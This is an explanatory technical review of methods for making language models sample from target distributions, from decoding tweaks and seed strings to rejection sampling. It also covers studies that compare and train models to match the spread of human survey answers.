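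Temperature can change which whole answer is most likely when answers have several tokens, because the decoder applies it at each step. Suppose a model writes "7" with probability 0.4 and "1" with probability 0.6, and always follows the "1" with "2" or "3", equally often. At a temperature of 1, the answer 7 has a probability of 40 percent, and 12 and 13 have 30 percent each. At a temperature of 0.5, the answer 7 falls to 31 percent, and 12 and 13 rise to 35 percent each.

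Gu and colleagues tested decoder settings on Qwen3 models, changing one at a time from the recommended values. For a uniform digit, the p-value stayed near zero at every temperature from 0 to 2. For a Gaussian, the highest p-value was $7 \times 10^{-8}$, at a temperature of 1.8. With 1,024 answers, this means the actual and expected shares of answers below a given point differed by up to about 0.09, compared with about 0.03 for a perfect sampler. Temperatures from 2.5 to 10 also failed, and the models increasingly wrote extreme values or left out the required answer box.

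### Removing unlikely tokens

Top-k sampling keeps only the $k$ most likely tokens. Top-p sampling keeps the most likely tokens until their probabilities add up to $p$. Both remove tokens, so neither can restore an answer that the model almost never gives. Gu and colleagues varied $k$ from 10 to unlimited and $p$ from 0.1 to 1, and no setting passed their tests.

Top-p also does little harm in most cases. For random integers from 1 to 30 at a temperature of 1, Ansari found that a top-p of 0.95 increased the TV distance from uniform by at most 0.082. The effect was larger for Qwen3-0.6B at a temperature of 0.7, where the probability of the most likely number rose from 58 to 80 percent and only five of the 30 numbers remained possible. On a second computer with a different number format, that probability rose to 68 percent and 11 numbers remained, because tiny rounding differences changed which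 numbers fell below the cutoff.

Ansari suggests that users who can see the model's probabilities rescale them over the valid numbers and sample from the result. This removes invalid replies but keeps the bias, because rescaling doesn't change the relative probabilities of valid numbers. Gemma 3 4B's distance of 0.966 from uniform was calculated after this rescaling. Ansari also suggests drawing the number with an external generator and passing it to the model, which does remove the bias.

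### Sampling from a weighted target

A decoder can also generate several candidates and choose among them using weights. Suppose a model answers "heads" 88 percent of the time and the target is a fair coin. To correct the odds, the decoder gives each tails answer a weight of 7.33 and each heads answer a weight of 1. It draws ten answers from the model, then picks one with probability proportional to its weight. The final answer is tails about 41 percent of the time, short of 50 because 28 percent of the groups contain no tails. With groups of 100, the figure is 49 percent.

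*Sequential Monte Carlo* applies this idea repeatedly during generation. The decoder keeps a set of partial texts, often called particles, and extends each by one or more tokens, then copies the promising ones and drops the others. This is useful when the weight depends on the finished text, as with the reward-defined targets that Khalifa and colleagues used for biographies.

To decide which partial texts are promising, *twisted* sequential Monte Carlo uses an estimate called a twist function. If $w(y)$ is the weight of a finished text, the ideal twist for a partial text $s$ is the average weight of its possible endings:

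$$\psi(s) = \sum_{c} P(c \mid s)\,w(sc)$$

where $c$ is a continuation. Suppose only biographies of scientists have a weight of 1 and all others have 0. If one partial biography has a 20 percent chance of turning out to be about a scientist and another has a 2 percent chance, the decoder should make ten times as many copies of the first.

This sum is too large to compute for ordinary text, so developers usually train a separate network to estimate it. When the tokens come from the original model, each step multiplies a particle's weight by $\psi(\text{new text})/\psi(\text{old text})$. The intermediate $\psi$ values cancel over the whole text, leaving the true final weight up to a constant. A poor twist therefore doesn't change the target, but the decoder needs more particles to approximate it.

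Running 64 particles takes roughly 64 times as much generation as running one, and the surviving texts often share the same opening, so they are not independent draws. The method also works only if the model proposes every important answer at least occasionally. If the odds against an answer are 2.5 million to one, as in GPT-4o's 70/30 choice, a set of 100 particles would include it about once in 25,000 runs.

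### Asking for a draw or for the distribution

Jang and colleagues tried ten prompts on GPT-4o, using five targets with two to five options. The first eight prompts asked for one answer per call, with 200 calls per target. The last two asked for a whole list or distribution in a single reply.

| What the prompt added or asked for | Average TV from target |
|---|---|
| Nothing beyond the request | 0.52 |
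| A report of the model's past frequencies | 0.47 |
| An apology for unclear instructions | 0.48 |
| The same kind of report, about "the assistant" | 0.50 |
| A warning about mode collapse | 0.52 |
| Twenty example draws | 0.50 |
| Steps for silently imagining a draw | 0.43 |
| A written sampling algorithm | 0.48 |
| A list of 20 draws | 0.03 |
| The probabilities, for a program to draw from | 0.03 |

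Some of the one-draw prompts helped with a single target. Asking the model to silently imagine a draw reduced the distance from 0.475 to 0.11 for a fair coin. Warning it about mode collapse reduced the distance from 0.30 to 0.125 for a 70/30 choice, but raised it from 0.60 to 0.78 for a target with most of its probability at the two ends.

The written algorithm is correct, but a model can still fail when carrying it out. The prompt told the model to add up the probabilities in order, invent a number $u$ between 0 and 1, and choose the option whose range contained $u$. For the 70/30 choice, A covers every number below 0.7. The model's invented numbers all lay between 0.23 and 0.65, so it chose A every time, even though it followed the procedure correctly. For the uniform choice from 1 to 5, the model also often failed to follow the procedure, and its answer matched its own $u$ in only 37.5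 percent of replies.

In *verbalized sampling*, the model lists possible answers with their probabilities, and ordinary software draws from that list. The paper of that name proposed the method alongside its account of typicality bias, and Jang and colleagues' version works the same way. In their test, the prompt already stated the probabilities and the model only had to copy them, so the result does not show how accurate the probabilities would be if the model had to supply them itself, as it would for random cities or survey answers. The remaining distance of 0.03 is no more than the random variation expected in 200 software draws. The method also has the limitation that the software can never draw an answer the model leaves off its list.

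The lists of 20 had the right frequencies, but Jang and colleagues found that the order of the items was almost the same in every list, with a correlation of at least 0.966. The items were therefore not 20 random draws. For a fair coin, the model mostly alternated heads and tails. For an uneven choice among five options, it wrote runs of the same value. A program can still use such a list by picking one item at random, but taking the first item would bring back the original bias.

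Longer lists worked better because they could match the target proportions more closely. For a uniform choice from 1 to 5, the distance from the target was 0.60 with one item, 0.24 with two and zero with five. A target of 40, 30, 15, 10 and 5 percent needs at least 20 items for an exact match. Five newer models also wrote lists of 20 with distances of at most 0.05, although their single draws were more than 0.20 from the target in 21 of 25 tests.

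### Showing the model its earlier answers

A model can correct an imbalance in its earlier answers if they are included in the prompt. Gu and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for one digit at a time and included all its previous digits in the prompt. The frequencies became reasonably close to uniform, although the same method did poorly on a Gaussian. The model also tended not to repeat recent digits, so each digit was partly predictable from the ones before it.

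Showing the model only its last answer worked much worse. The model jumped back and forth between low digits, mainly 1 and 2, and digits around 7. When Gu and colleagues asked for all the digits in one reply, the sequence sometimes repeated every ten values. This gives the right number of each digit but makes every value after the first ten predictable.

Including the history also takes more time, because each call must wait for the previous one. Including the history works well for tasks like balancing the answer positions in a single exam. But an opponent who can see past moves could exploit the pattern, and a simulation that needs each person's answer to be independent would count related answers as separate evidence.

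### Supplying a random number

The model doesn't have to invent any randomness if the prompt includes a fresh random number. It only has to convert that number into an outcome. Suppose the target for a direction is left 20 percent, right 40 percent, up 30 percent and down 10 percent, and the supplied number is 0.639. The conversion has three steps:

1. Add up the probabilities in order, which gives 0.2, 0.6, 0.9 and 1.
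2. Assign each direction the range up to its total. Left covers 0 to 0.2, right 0.2 to 0.6, up 0.6 to 0.9, and down 0.9 to 1.
3. Choose the direction whose range contains 0.639, which is up.

For a Gaussian, the model must find the point with the given share of the distribution below it. In one example from Gu and colleagues, the supplied number was 0.025, the mean was −23 and the standard deviation was 1. Qwen3-32B calculated that 2.5 percent of a Gaussian lies more than 1.96 standard deviations below the mean, and answered −24.96.

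Whether a model can do this depends on its size. In the Qwen3 family, models with 4 billion or more parameters passed the test for uniform digits, and those with 8 billion or more passed the test for a Gaussian. The four larger models had identical p-values of 0.23 on the digits, probably because they converted the same supplied numbers into the same digits without error.

Gu and colleagues also gave models the code of a pseudorandom number generator and a starting seed, but no way to run the code, so the models had to do the arithmetic in writing. Qwen3-8B produced the right digit 97.5 percent of the time and Gemini 2.5 Pro 94.3 percent, but Qwen3-1.7B only 21.3 percent. The generator for a Gaussian was harder, because it needs two random numbers and the second requires multiplying very large integers. Each call also needed a different seed from outside, because when the models chose their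 own seeds, they picked some more often than others and the bias returned.

Giving the model a random number, instead of having a program pick the outcome, makes most sense when the model has to work out the options itself or use the number in a way that is hard to program, such as varying the plot of a story.

### A seed string written by the model

*String Seed of Thought* (Misaki and Akiba, 2025) prompts the model to write a complex random string, reason about how to use the whole string as a source of randomness, and then give its answer. The model chooses the calculation. For equal probabilities, it usually adds up the characters' numeric codes and takes the remainder after division. For unequal ones, it often uses a more complicated formula that also depends on each character's position.

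Suppose the string is "K7mP9xQ2" and the target is a coin that lands heads 70 percent of the time. The character codes are 75, 55, 109, 80, 57, 120, 81 and 50, which add up to 627. Dividing by 10 leaves a remainder of 7. If remainders 0 to 6 mean heads and 7 to 9 mean tails, the answer is tails.

Adding many characters can cancel out their individual biases. Suppose each character's code is odd with probability 0.7, independently of the others. The probability that the sum of $n$ codes is even is

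$$\frac{1 + (1 - 2 \times 0.7)^n}{2} = \frac{1 + (-0.4)^n}{2}$$

This is 58 percent for two characters and 50.03 percent for eight. Misaki and Akiba prove a general bound of this kind for independent characters. They also prove one for characters that depend on earlier ones, if no character is too predictable and the conversion formula is picked at random from a suitable family. A model that picks the formula itself may not satisfy the last condition.

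Misaki and Akiba tested five models with 100 calls per target, repeating each test ten times. The direct prompt also asked for reasoning, so the main difference between the prompts was the string. The table shows the average Jensen–Shannon divergence for a 70/30 coin and for a choice among nine options, one at 36 percent and the others at 8 percent each.

| Model | Coin, direct | Coin, string | Nine options, direct | Nine options, string |
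|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.111 | 0.004 | 0.297 | 0.045 |
| GPT-4o | 0.117 | 0.010 | 0.290 | 0.034 |
| o4-mini-high | 0.086 | 0.013 | 0.062 | 0.019 |
| QwQ-32B | 0.110 | 0.002 | 0.261 | 0.011 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.070 | 0.002 | 0.138 | 0.018 |
| Software generator | | 0.002 | | 0.014 |

A model that always gives the likelier side of the coin, as GPT-4o did without the string, scores 0.117. With the string, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1 came close to the software generator. But 100 calls are too few to reveal small errors, so the two models might still fail a test with thousands of calls.

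Using 50 paraphrases of the prompt and shuffling the options was the strongest alternative in tests on DeepSeek-R1. This worked well for equal probabilities but less well for unequal ones. Shuffling spreads a preference for one position over all the options, which pushes their frequencies towards equality rather than towards the stated odds.

String seeds also helped in rock-paper-scissors. The model played against ten programs that looked for patterns in all previous moves, while the model was given no history. With string seeds, its average score in 100-game matches was close to zero, the expected result for random play. It scored lower when prompted to follow the optimal random strategy without a string, and it lost consistently when it could choose moves freely.

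For open-ended requests, which give no list to select from, the model can use the string to shape the content of its answer. On NoveltyBench, DeepSeek-R1 gave an average of 6.19 distinct answers out of eight with a string, compared with 4.70 with a direct prompt and 5.57 at a temperature of 1. The utility score was 5.92 with the string, 5.17 with the direct prompt and 6.03 at a temperature of 1. In creative tasks, the model often made a template and used different parts of the string to fill in the details.

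### When the seed is biased

A model may write similar strings in every call, even if each string looks random. *Mutual Debiasing via Dual-Seed Comparison for Probabilistic Sampling in Large Language Models* reports that Qwen3.5-27B repeatedly began its strings with "K7mP9xQ2". If a model wrote only those eight characters, the calculation above would give tails every time. Longer strings help only if the later characters vary from call to call.

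The paper also asked six models for 1,000 strings of 16 characters each. All six used some characters far more often than others, and Kimi-K2.5 used only 29 of the 95 available. Uneven character frequencies can still give a fair result, because summing many characters can cancel the unevenness. Repeated strings are a more serious problem, because a fixed calculation always gives the same answer for the same string.

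In the paper's remedy, *dual-seed comparison*, the model writes two strings and compares them character by character. Each position gives 1 if the first string's character has the higher character code and 0 otherwise. With "K7mP" and "9xQ2", the comparisons are 75 against 57, 55 against 120, 109 against 81, and 80 against 50. They give 1011, which is binary for 11. Dividing 11 by the 16 possible values gives 0.6875, which is below 0.7, so a coin with a 70 percent chance of heads lands heads. The full method uses 16 positions, which allow 65,536 values, and the model shuffles each string before comparing them.

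If the two characters at a position are independent and have the same distribution, each is equally likely to be the larger, however uneven that distribution is. The only remaining bias comes from ties, which count as 0:

$$P(1) = \frac{1-\gamma}{2}$$

where $\gamma$ is the probability of a tie. With 29 equally common characters, $\gamma$ is 3.4 percent and a 1 comes up 48.3 percent of the time. The model writes both strings in the same reply, however, so the second can depend on the first.

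The experiments covered five models and five continuous distributions, with five sets of 200 calls for each combination. The table shows the Kolmogorov–Smirnov gap for a uniform number between 0 and 1. A perfect sampler would average about 0.06.

| Model | Direct | String seed | Dual seed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.717 | 0.241 | 0.141 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.332 | 0.373 | 0.082 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 0.303 | 0.117 | 0.104 |
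| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.268 | 0.184 | 0.082 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.272 | 0.162 | 0.089 |

The dual-seed method had the smallest gap in 24 of 25 cases across all five distributions. String seeds sometimes did worse than a direct request, raising Claude Opus 4.6's gap on a gamma distribution from 0.558 to 0.905. The comparison may understate what string seeds can do, because the experiment limited them to 16 characters and because Misaki and Akiba designed them mainly for choosing among listed options and for varied writing.

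Most of the remaining error came from the strings. When a program did the later arithmetic, shuffling reduced Claude Opus 4.6's gap on the uniform target from 0.342 to 0.137, and replacing the model's strings with strings from a software generator reduced it to 0.055. Arithmetic mistakes mattered less than one might expect. MiniMax-M2.5 got every character comparison right in fewer than a quarter of its replies, but its final numbers were still fairly evenly spread. Its written working was therefore often wrong even when the frequencies looked good.

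A simpler version without shuffling worked well for exam questions. Qwen3.5-9B put the correct answer at C in 64 percent of questions with a direct prompt, 38 percent with a string seed and 25 percent with two seeds. When the model wrote image prompts, two seeds reduced the share of women from 78 to 48 percent, close to the target of 50.5 percent. Coat colours improved but remained uneven, with brown at 5 percent and blue at 21 percent against a target of 14 percent each.

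### Accepting or rejecting a proposed answer

In *Flipping Against All Odds*, Xiao, Zenn and colleagues (2025) adapt *rejection sampling*, a standard method for turning draws from one distribution into draws from another, and call their version *verbalized rejection sampling*. A program flips a fair coin and asks the model whether to keep the result. If the model rejects it, the program flips again.

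Suppose the target is 70 percent heads. The correct rule is to always accept heads and to accept tails with probability $0.3/0.7 = 0.43$. Heads then makes up $0.5/(0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.43) = 0.7$ of the accepted flips. On average, the program needs 1.4 proposals for each accepted flip.

The model still has to make a random decision about each tails, but mistakes have a smaller effect. If it accepts all heads and a share $a$ of tails, the final share of heads is $1/(1+a)$. Accepting 30 percent of tails instead of 43 percent, a 13-point error, raises the share of heads by 7 points, from 70 to 77 percent. A model that always makes the same decision still fails, giving 100 percent heads if it rejects every tails and 50 percent if it accepts them all. For a fair coin, the model should accept every flip, so the program provides all the randomness.

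Xiao and colleagues tested 101 coins, with probabilities from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01, using 100 draws per coin. With Llama 3.1 70B, the average TV distance over four wordings fell from 0.20 for direct requests to 0.06 with rejection sampling. A perfect sampler would average about 0.03. For direct requests, stating only the probability of a 1 gave a distance of 0.25, while stating the probabilities of both outcomes reduced it to 0.12. The best wording differed between models.

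### Why the studies disagree

Jang and colleagues' sampling algorithm failed on GPT-4o, while Misaki and Akiba's string seeds worked fairly well on the same model. The algorithm depended on a single invented number, which nearly always fell in a narrow range. A string has many characters, and small variations in each can combine into a much less predictable result. The room for calculation may also have differed, since Jang and colleagues normally limited replies to 50 tokens.

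Results also differ on whether longer reasoning helps. Misaki and Akiba asked s1.1-32B, a reasoning model, for integers from 0 to 127 and found that the answers became more uniform as the reasoning grew from about 500 to 30,000 tokens. Xiao and colleagues tested lengths from 0 to 500 words. Llama 3.1 improved slightly, but GPT-4.1-nano and Qwen2.5 did not improve consistently and sometimes got worse. The ranges barely overlap, so both results could be correct. The tasks also differed, because Misaki and Akiba's prompt told the model to derive its answer from a string, so it had a use for the extra reasoning.

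Weak models can fail at the conversion even when the seed is good. Misaki and Akiba report that models with fewer than about 8 billion parameters may fail to carry out a suitable calculation. This may partly explain why Baldelli and colleagues found string seeds less effective than fine-tuning, since their 12 models included several small ones.

How a study collects its draws can matter more than the prompt. In another experiment, Misaki and Akiba generated 100 strings at a temperature of 0, with all the earlier strings included in each new prompt, and found that longer reasoning made the strings more complex. If the prompt had stayed the same, every call would normally have given the same string, and every coin flip based on it would have had the same result.

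## Matching the spread of answers in a human population

The odds for a survey question have to come from people, unlike the odds of a coin, which a developer can write down. In the witness-advantage experiments on survey questions, the prompt stated how people in a country had answered, so the model only had to sample answers in those proportions. Researchers who want to simulate respondents often don't have these figures, so the model must estimate the distribution as well as sample from it.

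### Proportional shares and equal shares

In *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024) call a model *distributionally pluralistic* if it gives each answer as often as a given population does. They distinguish this from *Overton pluralism*, in which one reply presents every reasonable answer, and from *steerable pluralism*, in which the model adopts a perspective the user names.

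Distributional pluralism means giving each view the weight it has in the population, rather than equal weight. Jo (2026), in *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, gives the example of a Pew Research Center question about more federal spending on education. About 54 percent of respondents called it a top priority, 34 percent called it important but not a top priority, 8 percent called it a lower priority, and 4 percent opposed it. A model that gave each answer a quarter of the time would have a TV distance of 0.38 from the respondents' distribution, and one that always gave the most popular answer would have a distance of 0.46.

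Some methods give equal weight to each community rather than to each person's answer. *Demographic Pluralism* (2026) describes one, Modular Pluralism, that produces a distribution for each broad community and takes the unweighted average of these distributions. If one community is nine times as large as another, each member of the smaller community has nine times as much influence on the result as each member of the larger one.

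Matching a population's spread of answers also has drawbacks. Sorensen and colleagues point out that a model that does this repeats harmful opinions as often as people in the population hold them, and that a company may want its customer support to be predictable. It is also unclear which population a general-purpose chatbot should match.

### Estimating the target

Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, estimate the target for a question $q$ from survey responses:

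$$D(q) = \sum_h w_h\,F(h,q)$$

Here $F(h,q)$ is the answer that respondent $h$ chose, and the weights $w_h$ add up to 1 and correct for groups that are over- or underrepresented in the sample. Suppose 70 of 100 respondents are over age 50, but only half the population is. If 80 percent of the older respondents and 40 percent of the younger ones say yes, the raw share of yes answers is 68 percent and the weighted share is 60 percent.

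Survey weights cannot correct for how a question is worded. Santurkar and colleagues note that answers can change with how specific a question is, and that respondents may give the answer they think others will approve of. They also leave out refusals when comparing opinions, so their target describes only the people who chose one of the other answers.

Even a perfectly worded survey has sampling error. *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data* (Suh, Jahanparast et al., 2025) estimates this error by repeatedly drawing new samples from a survey's respondents. These samples had an average Wasserstein distance of 0.031 from the original results, compared with 0.178 for a uniform distribution over the answer options. The distance was 0.013 for people aged 65 and over and 0.043 for people who had not finished high school. A model cannot usefully get much closer to the published results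 than these distances, because it would be fitting random variation in one sample.

The researcher must also decide whether a simulated answer represents one person or a group. One person asked the same question twice will usually answer the same way, but a description such as "a Republican woman with a college degree" fits many people who disagree with each other.

A model can match a population's overall level of support for a policy while making large errors within groups. Suppose 60 percent of Republicans and 40 percent of Democrats support a policy, and the two groups are the same size. A model that always gives each group's majority answer would show every Republican supporting the policy and every Democrat opposing it. Overall support would still be correct at 50 percent, but the gap between the parties would grow from 20 points to 100. If 60 percent of both parties supported the policy,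 the same model would produce 100 percent support, so the total would be wrong too.

### Early comparisons with opinion polls

Santurkar and colleagues built a dataset called OpinionQA from 15 Pew polls, with 1,498 questions and results for 60 US demographic groups. They gave the questions to nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs and read the probability of each answer letter. Their alignment score numbers the $N$ answers in order and converts the Wasserstein distance $W$ to a scale on which 1 is a perfect match:

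$$1 - \frac{W}{N-1}$$

Each of the 60 groups matched the overall population better than any of the models did. The base model davinci scored 0.79 against the answers of political moderates and 0.77 against those of very conservative respondents, while the RLHF-trained text-davinci-003 scored 0.71 and 0.66. The OpenAI models trained on human feedback matched liberal, educated and wealthy people best, whereas the base models were closest to moderates and people on lower incomes.

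Text-davinci-003 typically gave one option a probability above 99 percent. On contentious topics, its answers resembled the most common answers among liberals and moderates but did not reflect the disagreement within those groups. For example, it gave Joe Biden an approval rating above 99 percent.

Santurkar and colleagues also told the models which of 22 groups to imitate when answering 500 contentious questions. Most models improved a little, but usually by a similar amount for every group, so they still did worse on the groups they had matched worst before.

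### Stating a distribution and producing it

Those results came from the model's probabilities for the answer letters. *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models* (Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto, 2024) compared this method with having the model write 30 simulated answers and with having it state the percentage for each option, as in verbalized sampling. The questions came from OpinionQA, an international opinion dataset, and a new survey in which 346 people rated how likely they were to read various books. The table shows the average TV distance from the human answers.

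| Model | Stated percentages | List of 30 answers | Letter probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.229 | 0.278 | 0.550 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.291 | 0.318 | 0.455 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.244 | 0.328 | 0.495 |
| Equal shares for all options | 0.363 | | |

The letter probabilities were further from the human answers than equal probabilities for every option would have been, although the same models could state fairly accurate percentages. The lists may have been less accurate than the stated percentages partly because they were short, since even 30 random draws from the human answers would have an average distance of 0.115.

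The stated percentages were still not very accurate. When Meister and colleagues asked people to estimate how groups would answer the OpinionQA and book questions, the average distance for people's estimates was 0.250, compared with 0.204 for GPT-4. But people are known to be poor judges of what their political opponents think, so GPT-4 could do better than them without being very accurate.

Naming a group also led to stereotyping. When asked how likely they were to read a book, models told to answer as Democrats chose "very unlikely" 13 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent of actual Democrats in the survey. They chose "very likely" 25 percent of the time, compared with 12 percent of actual Democrats. Showing the models the group's real answers to five similar questions greatly reduced these errors.

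A model can say that one answer is the most popular but choose another itself. *Speak vs. Know* (2026) finds that the percentages a model states better match the shape of human opinion, while the probabilities it assigns to the answer letters better reflect what it will answer. So a model that states accurate percentages may still simulate respondents inaccurately.

*Emulate or Estimate?* (Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues, 2026) tested simulation and estimation in three base models and their post-trained versions. In the simulation, each model played an interviewee and answered 59 economic questions in its own words, and another model assigned each reply to one of four survey options. In the estimation, each model directly stated the percentage for each option.

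| Model | Simulated, base | Simulated, post-trained | Stated, base | Stated, post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 0.263 | 0.458 | 0.236 | 0.213 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.248 | 0.372 | 0.278 | 0.285 |
| Olmo 3 32B | 0.274 | 0.427 | 0.223 | 0.185 |

These are total variation (TV) distances, and giving every answer an equal share would score 0.271. The base models were better simulators than the post-trained ones, but by this measure they barely beat equal shares. They clearly beat equal shares on Wasserstein distance, so their wrong answers tended to be close to the right ones on the scale. The assigning model also introduced error, since it agreed only moderately well with a human expert.

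Differences between demographic groups were about 70 percent of their real size in the base models' answers and about twice their real size in the post-trained models' answers. One would expect this exaggeration from a model that mostly gives each group's majority answer.

### One hundred simulated respondents

Jang and colleagues tested the usual way of simulating a survey, which is to have a model answer as many different personas. They wrote 100 personas, each specifying race, sex, age, education, income and party, in combinations drawn from a Pew survey. GPT-4o answered 100 OpinionQA questions with five-point answer scales, once as each persona. The pooled answers had an average total variation (TV) distance of 0.46 from Pew's results. The average distance for a random sample of 100 real respondents would be about 0.08 at most.

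To test whether a persona's answers varied, the researchers paired five personas with 20 questions and ran each of the 100 combinations 50 times. In 57 combinations, the answer was the same every time. In 80, including those 57, one answer appeared in more than 90 percent of calls. A persona's six attributes describe a group whose members disagree, so its answers should vary, whereas constant answers would be reasonable for a particular person.

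When Jang and colleagues instead drew personas from the people who had answered each question, the distance was 0.48, not significantly different from before, so the mix of personas did not cause the mismatch.

Asking GPT-4o for the population's percentages in a single call, without personas, reduced the distance to 0.22. Even on the 25 questions where the stated percentages were least accurate, they were closer to the human answers than the personas were, with a distance of 0.34 compared with 0.49. Stated percentages were also closer than personas with three open-weight models of 7 or 8 billion parameters.

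Without survey results to check against, however, nobody can tell whether the percentages are right. In *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions*, Huang, Diggans and colleagues (2026) asked nine models for travellers' preferences among 300 US airports. Each model's top choices soon stabilised over repeated calls, but they differed greatly between models, even within the Llama family. Changing the model affected the answers more than changing the prompt. A model may therefore give consistent percentages that are consistently wrong.

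### Whether varied wording adds real differences

A simulation in which each person must act on their own answer needs individual answers, not just percentages. For such simulations, Jang and colleagues propose *Prompt-Perturbed Argyle*, named after the lead author of an influential study of simulated respondents. For each call, the method randomly picks one of four orders for the answer options, one of three phrasings of the question and one of three positions for the persona in the prompt. It does not change the persona or increase the number of calls.

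This reduced the average TV distance from 0.46 to 0.36. Changes to spacing, punctuation and opening words had almost no effect on the spread of answers and did not improve accuracy.

The improvement could come from capturing real differences between people or just from a wider spread of answers. When a model nearly always gives one answer, almost any added variety brings it closer to a population whose answers vary. In a test on 20 questions, each unit of added entropy reduced the TV distance by 0.27 with the varied prompts and by 0.21 with a higher temperature. Raising the temperature adds no information about people, so this suggests that much of the benefit comes from spread alone.

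Jang and colleagues give three reasons to think that varied prompts do more than even out the answers. Republican and Democratic personas differed significantly on 33 of 50 questions with varied prompts, up from 27. The correlation between the simulated party gaps and the real ones rose from 0.57 to 0.68, though with 50 questions a rise of that size could be chance. In two open-weight models, each model's pooled answers moved closer to the percentages that model stated, and ended up closer to those than to equal shares.

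A model could pass the last test just by adding random noise to its answers. Suppose it states 10, 20, 40, 20 and 10 percent for the five options, but every persona picks the middle one. Replacing half of the answers with uniformly random ones would give 10, 10, 60, 10 and 10 percent. That is 0.2 from the stated percentages and 0.4 from equal shares, so it would pass. The evidence for better party differences is more relevant, but it does not show that the spread within each group is right. Showing this would require comparing each persona's repeated answers with those of real people who fit the same description.

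### Training on survey results

Fine-tuning can teach a model to produce the distribution of a group's answers. Suh and colleagues collected 3,229 questions from Pew surveys, with the answers of 22 US groups, and fine-tuned four base models. Each prompt specified a group and a question. The loss was the forward KL divergence from the distribution of the group's answers to the model's probabilities for the answer letters. A single draw from the trained model can therefore represent the answer of one member of the group.

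They tested the models on OpinionQA, whose polls were not in the training data, and on 133 questions from the General Social Survey, which a different organisation runs. The table shows average Wasserstein distances.

| Model | OpinionQA, before | After | General Social Survey, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.173 | 0.106 | 0.206 | 0.121 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.153 | 0.096 | 0.187 | 0.115 |
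| Llama 3 70B | 0.138 | 0.094 | 0.160 | 0.096 |
| Resampled respondents | 0.031 | | 0.033 | |

The improvement carried over to groups missing from the training data. The data had no results by age, but the distance between Llama 2's answers and those of people aged 18 to 29 fell from 0.185 to 0.096. Suh and colleagues also checked whether the model was using the group's name or had moved closer to Americans in general. They prompted it with one level of education and compared its answers with those of people at another. The mismatch was larger when the two levels were further apart, as it is among real people. The untrained model did not show this pattern.

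More data would probably help, but slowly. A quarter of the training set gave at least 72 percent of the improvement from the full set. Suh and colleagues extended this trend and estimate that 25 times as much data would reduce Mistral's distance to 0.07, still about twice the sampling error.

Survey data also goes out of date. Suh and colleagues leave open whether their models can follow opinions as they change. Grief-Albert and colleagues compared models trained on text up to 2024 or 2025 with a 2019 survey, so some of the apparent error may be real change in public opinion. Conversely, a model fine-tuned on old surveys could score well on other questions from the same years while misrepresenting people today.

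Jo found that even a model with 1 billion parameters can learn from OpinionQA. Fine-tuning reduced the Wasserstein distance on unseen questions from an average of 0.22 to 0.13. Choosing the best temperature for each question gave 0.11, but this requires already knowing how people answered. Transfer to another topic depended on how closely it was related to the training topic (politics and trust in institutions, for example, are closely related).

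Jo also trained the model on open-ended questions from the game show *Family Feud*, such as naming something other than books that people read, but the spread of human answers to these was harder to match. The average TV distance on unseen questions fell only from 0.74 to 0.67, and for about 20 percent of them the model still gave none of the answers people had given. This training also made the model less creative on unrelated tasks.

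### Spectrum Tuning

Sorensen, Newman and colleagues (2025), in *Spectrum Tuning*, trained models on the Spectrum Suite, a dataset of over 90 tasks built from more than 40 sources. The tasks cover many kinds of variation, including survey answers, chatbot preferences, random draws from mathematical distributions, and collections of interchangeable texts such as poems in one format. Each task has a description and a set of outputs, and some outputs are paired with an input, such as the survey question that a person answered.

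Training has four steps:

1. Choose a task and place several of its outputs after the description, in random order. For a survey, these might all be answers from one person.
2. Leave out the description in a fifth of the examples.
3. Calculate the usual next-token loss on the outputs only. If there is no description, skip the first output, since nothing yet indicates what it should be.
4. Update the model and continue through the data once. Repeated passes could make it memorise particular outputs.

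This trains the model to represent both a group and an individual. Before seeing any of a person's answers, it has only a description of them, so the best prediction is the spread of answers across everyone who fits that description. After seeing some answers, it should narrow its prediction to suit that person.

Sorensen and colleagues trained base models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families and tested them on seven datasets from outside the training data. They gave each model a description and a question, then measured the Jensen–Shannon divergence between its probabilities for the valid answers and the target. These are some of the results for Gemma 3 12B:

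| Task | Base | Instruction-tuned | Spectrum Tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| International opinion surveys | 0.094 | 0.270 | 0.077 |
| Personality questionnaire | 0.126 | 0.347 | 0.083 |
| Book preferences | 0.063 | 0.328 | 0.051 |
| Rotten Tomatoes film data | 0.032 | 0.134 | 0.032 |
| Draws from an urn | 0.071 | 0.185 | 0.021 |

Across all three models and seven datasets, Spectrum Tuning beat the base model in 10 of 21 comparisons, matched it in 10 and did worse in one. The gain over the base models was often small, but these scores exclude invalid replies. The base models put only about half of their probability on valid answers, while the Spectrum-tuned models put more than 90 percent there.

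The models also predicted individuals' answers fairly well. On the World Values Survey, the Spectrum-tuned Gemma model typically gave a person's actual answer a probability of about 26 percent, compared with 22 percent for the base model and 2 percent for the instruction-tuned model. All three models' most likely answers were correct 40 to 43 percent of the time, so the instruction-tuned model's main fault was assigning far too much probability to its wrong answers.

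After training on 3,900 examples from the Spectrum Suite, the average divergence was 0.086, compared with 0.111 after training on the same number of examples from tasks that test knowledge and ability. The base models scored 0.083, so the small training set did not improve on them. Training on the full set of 38,800 examples reduced the average divergence to 0.069.

Spectrum Tuning does not produce a finished assistant. The trained models performed about as well as their base models on general tests, and usually worse than the instruction-tuned versions. They often failed to follow requirements such as "in five words". The method also starts from a base model, which many companies do not release. Sorensen and colleagues tested it only on models with 8 to 14 billion parameters.
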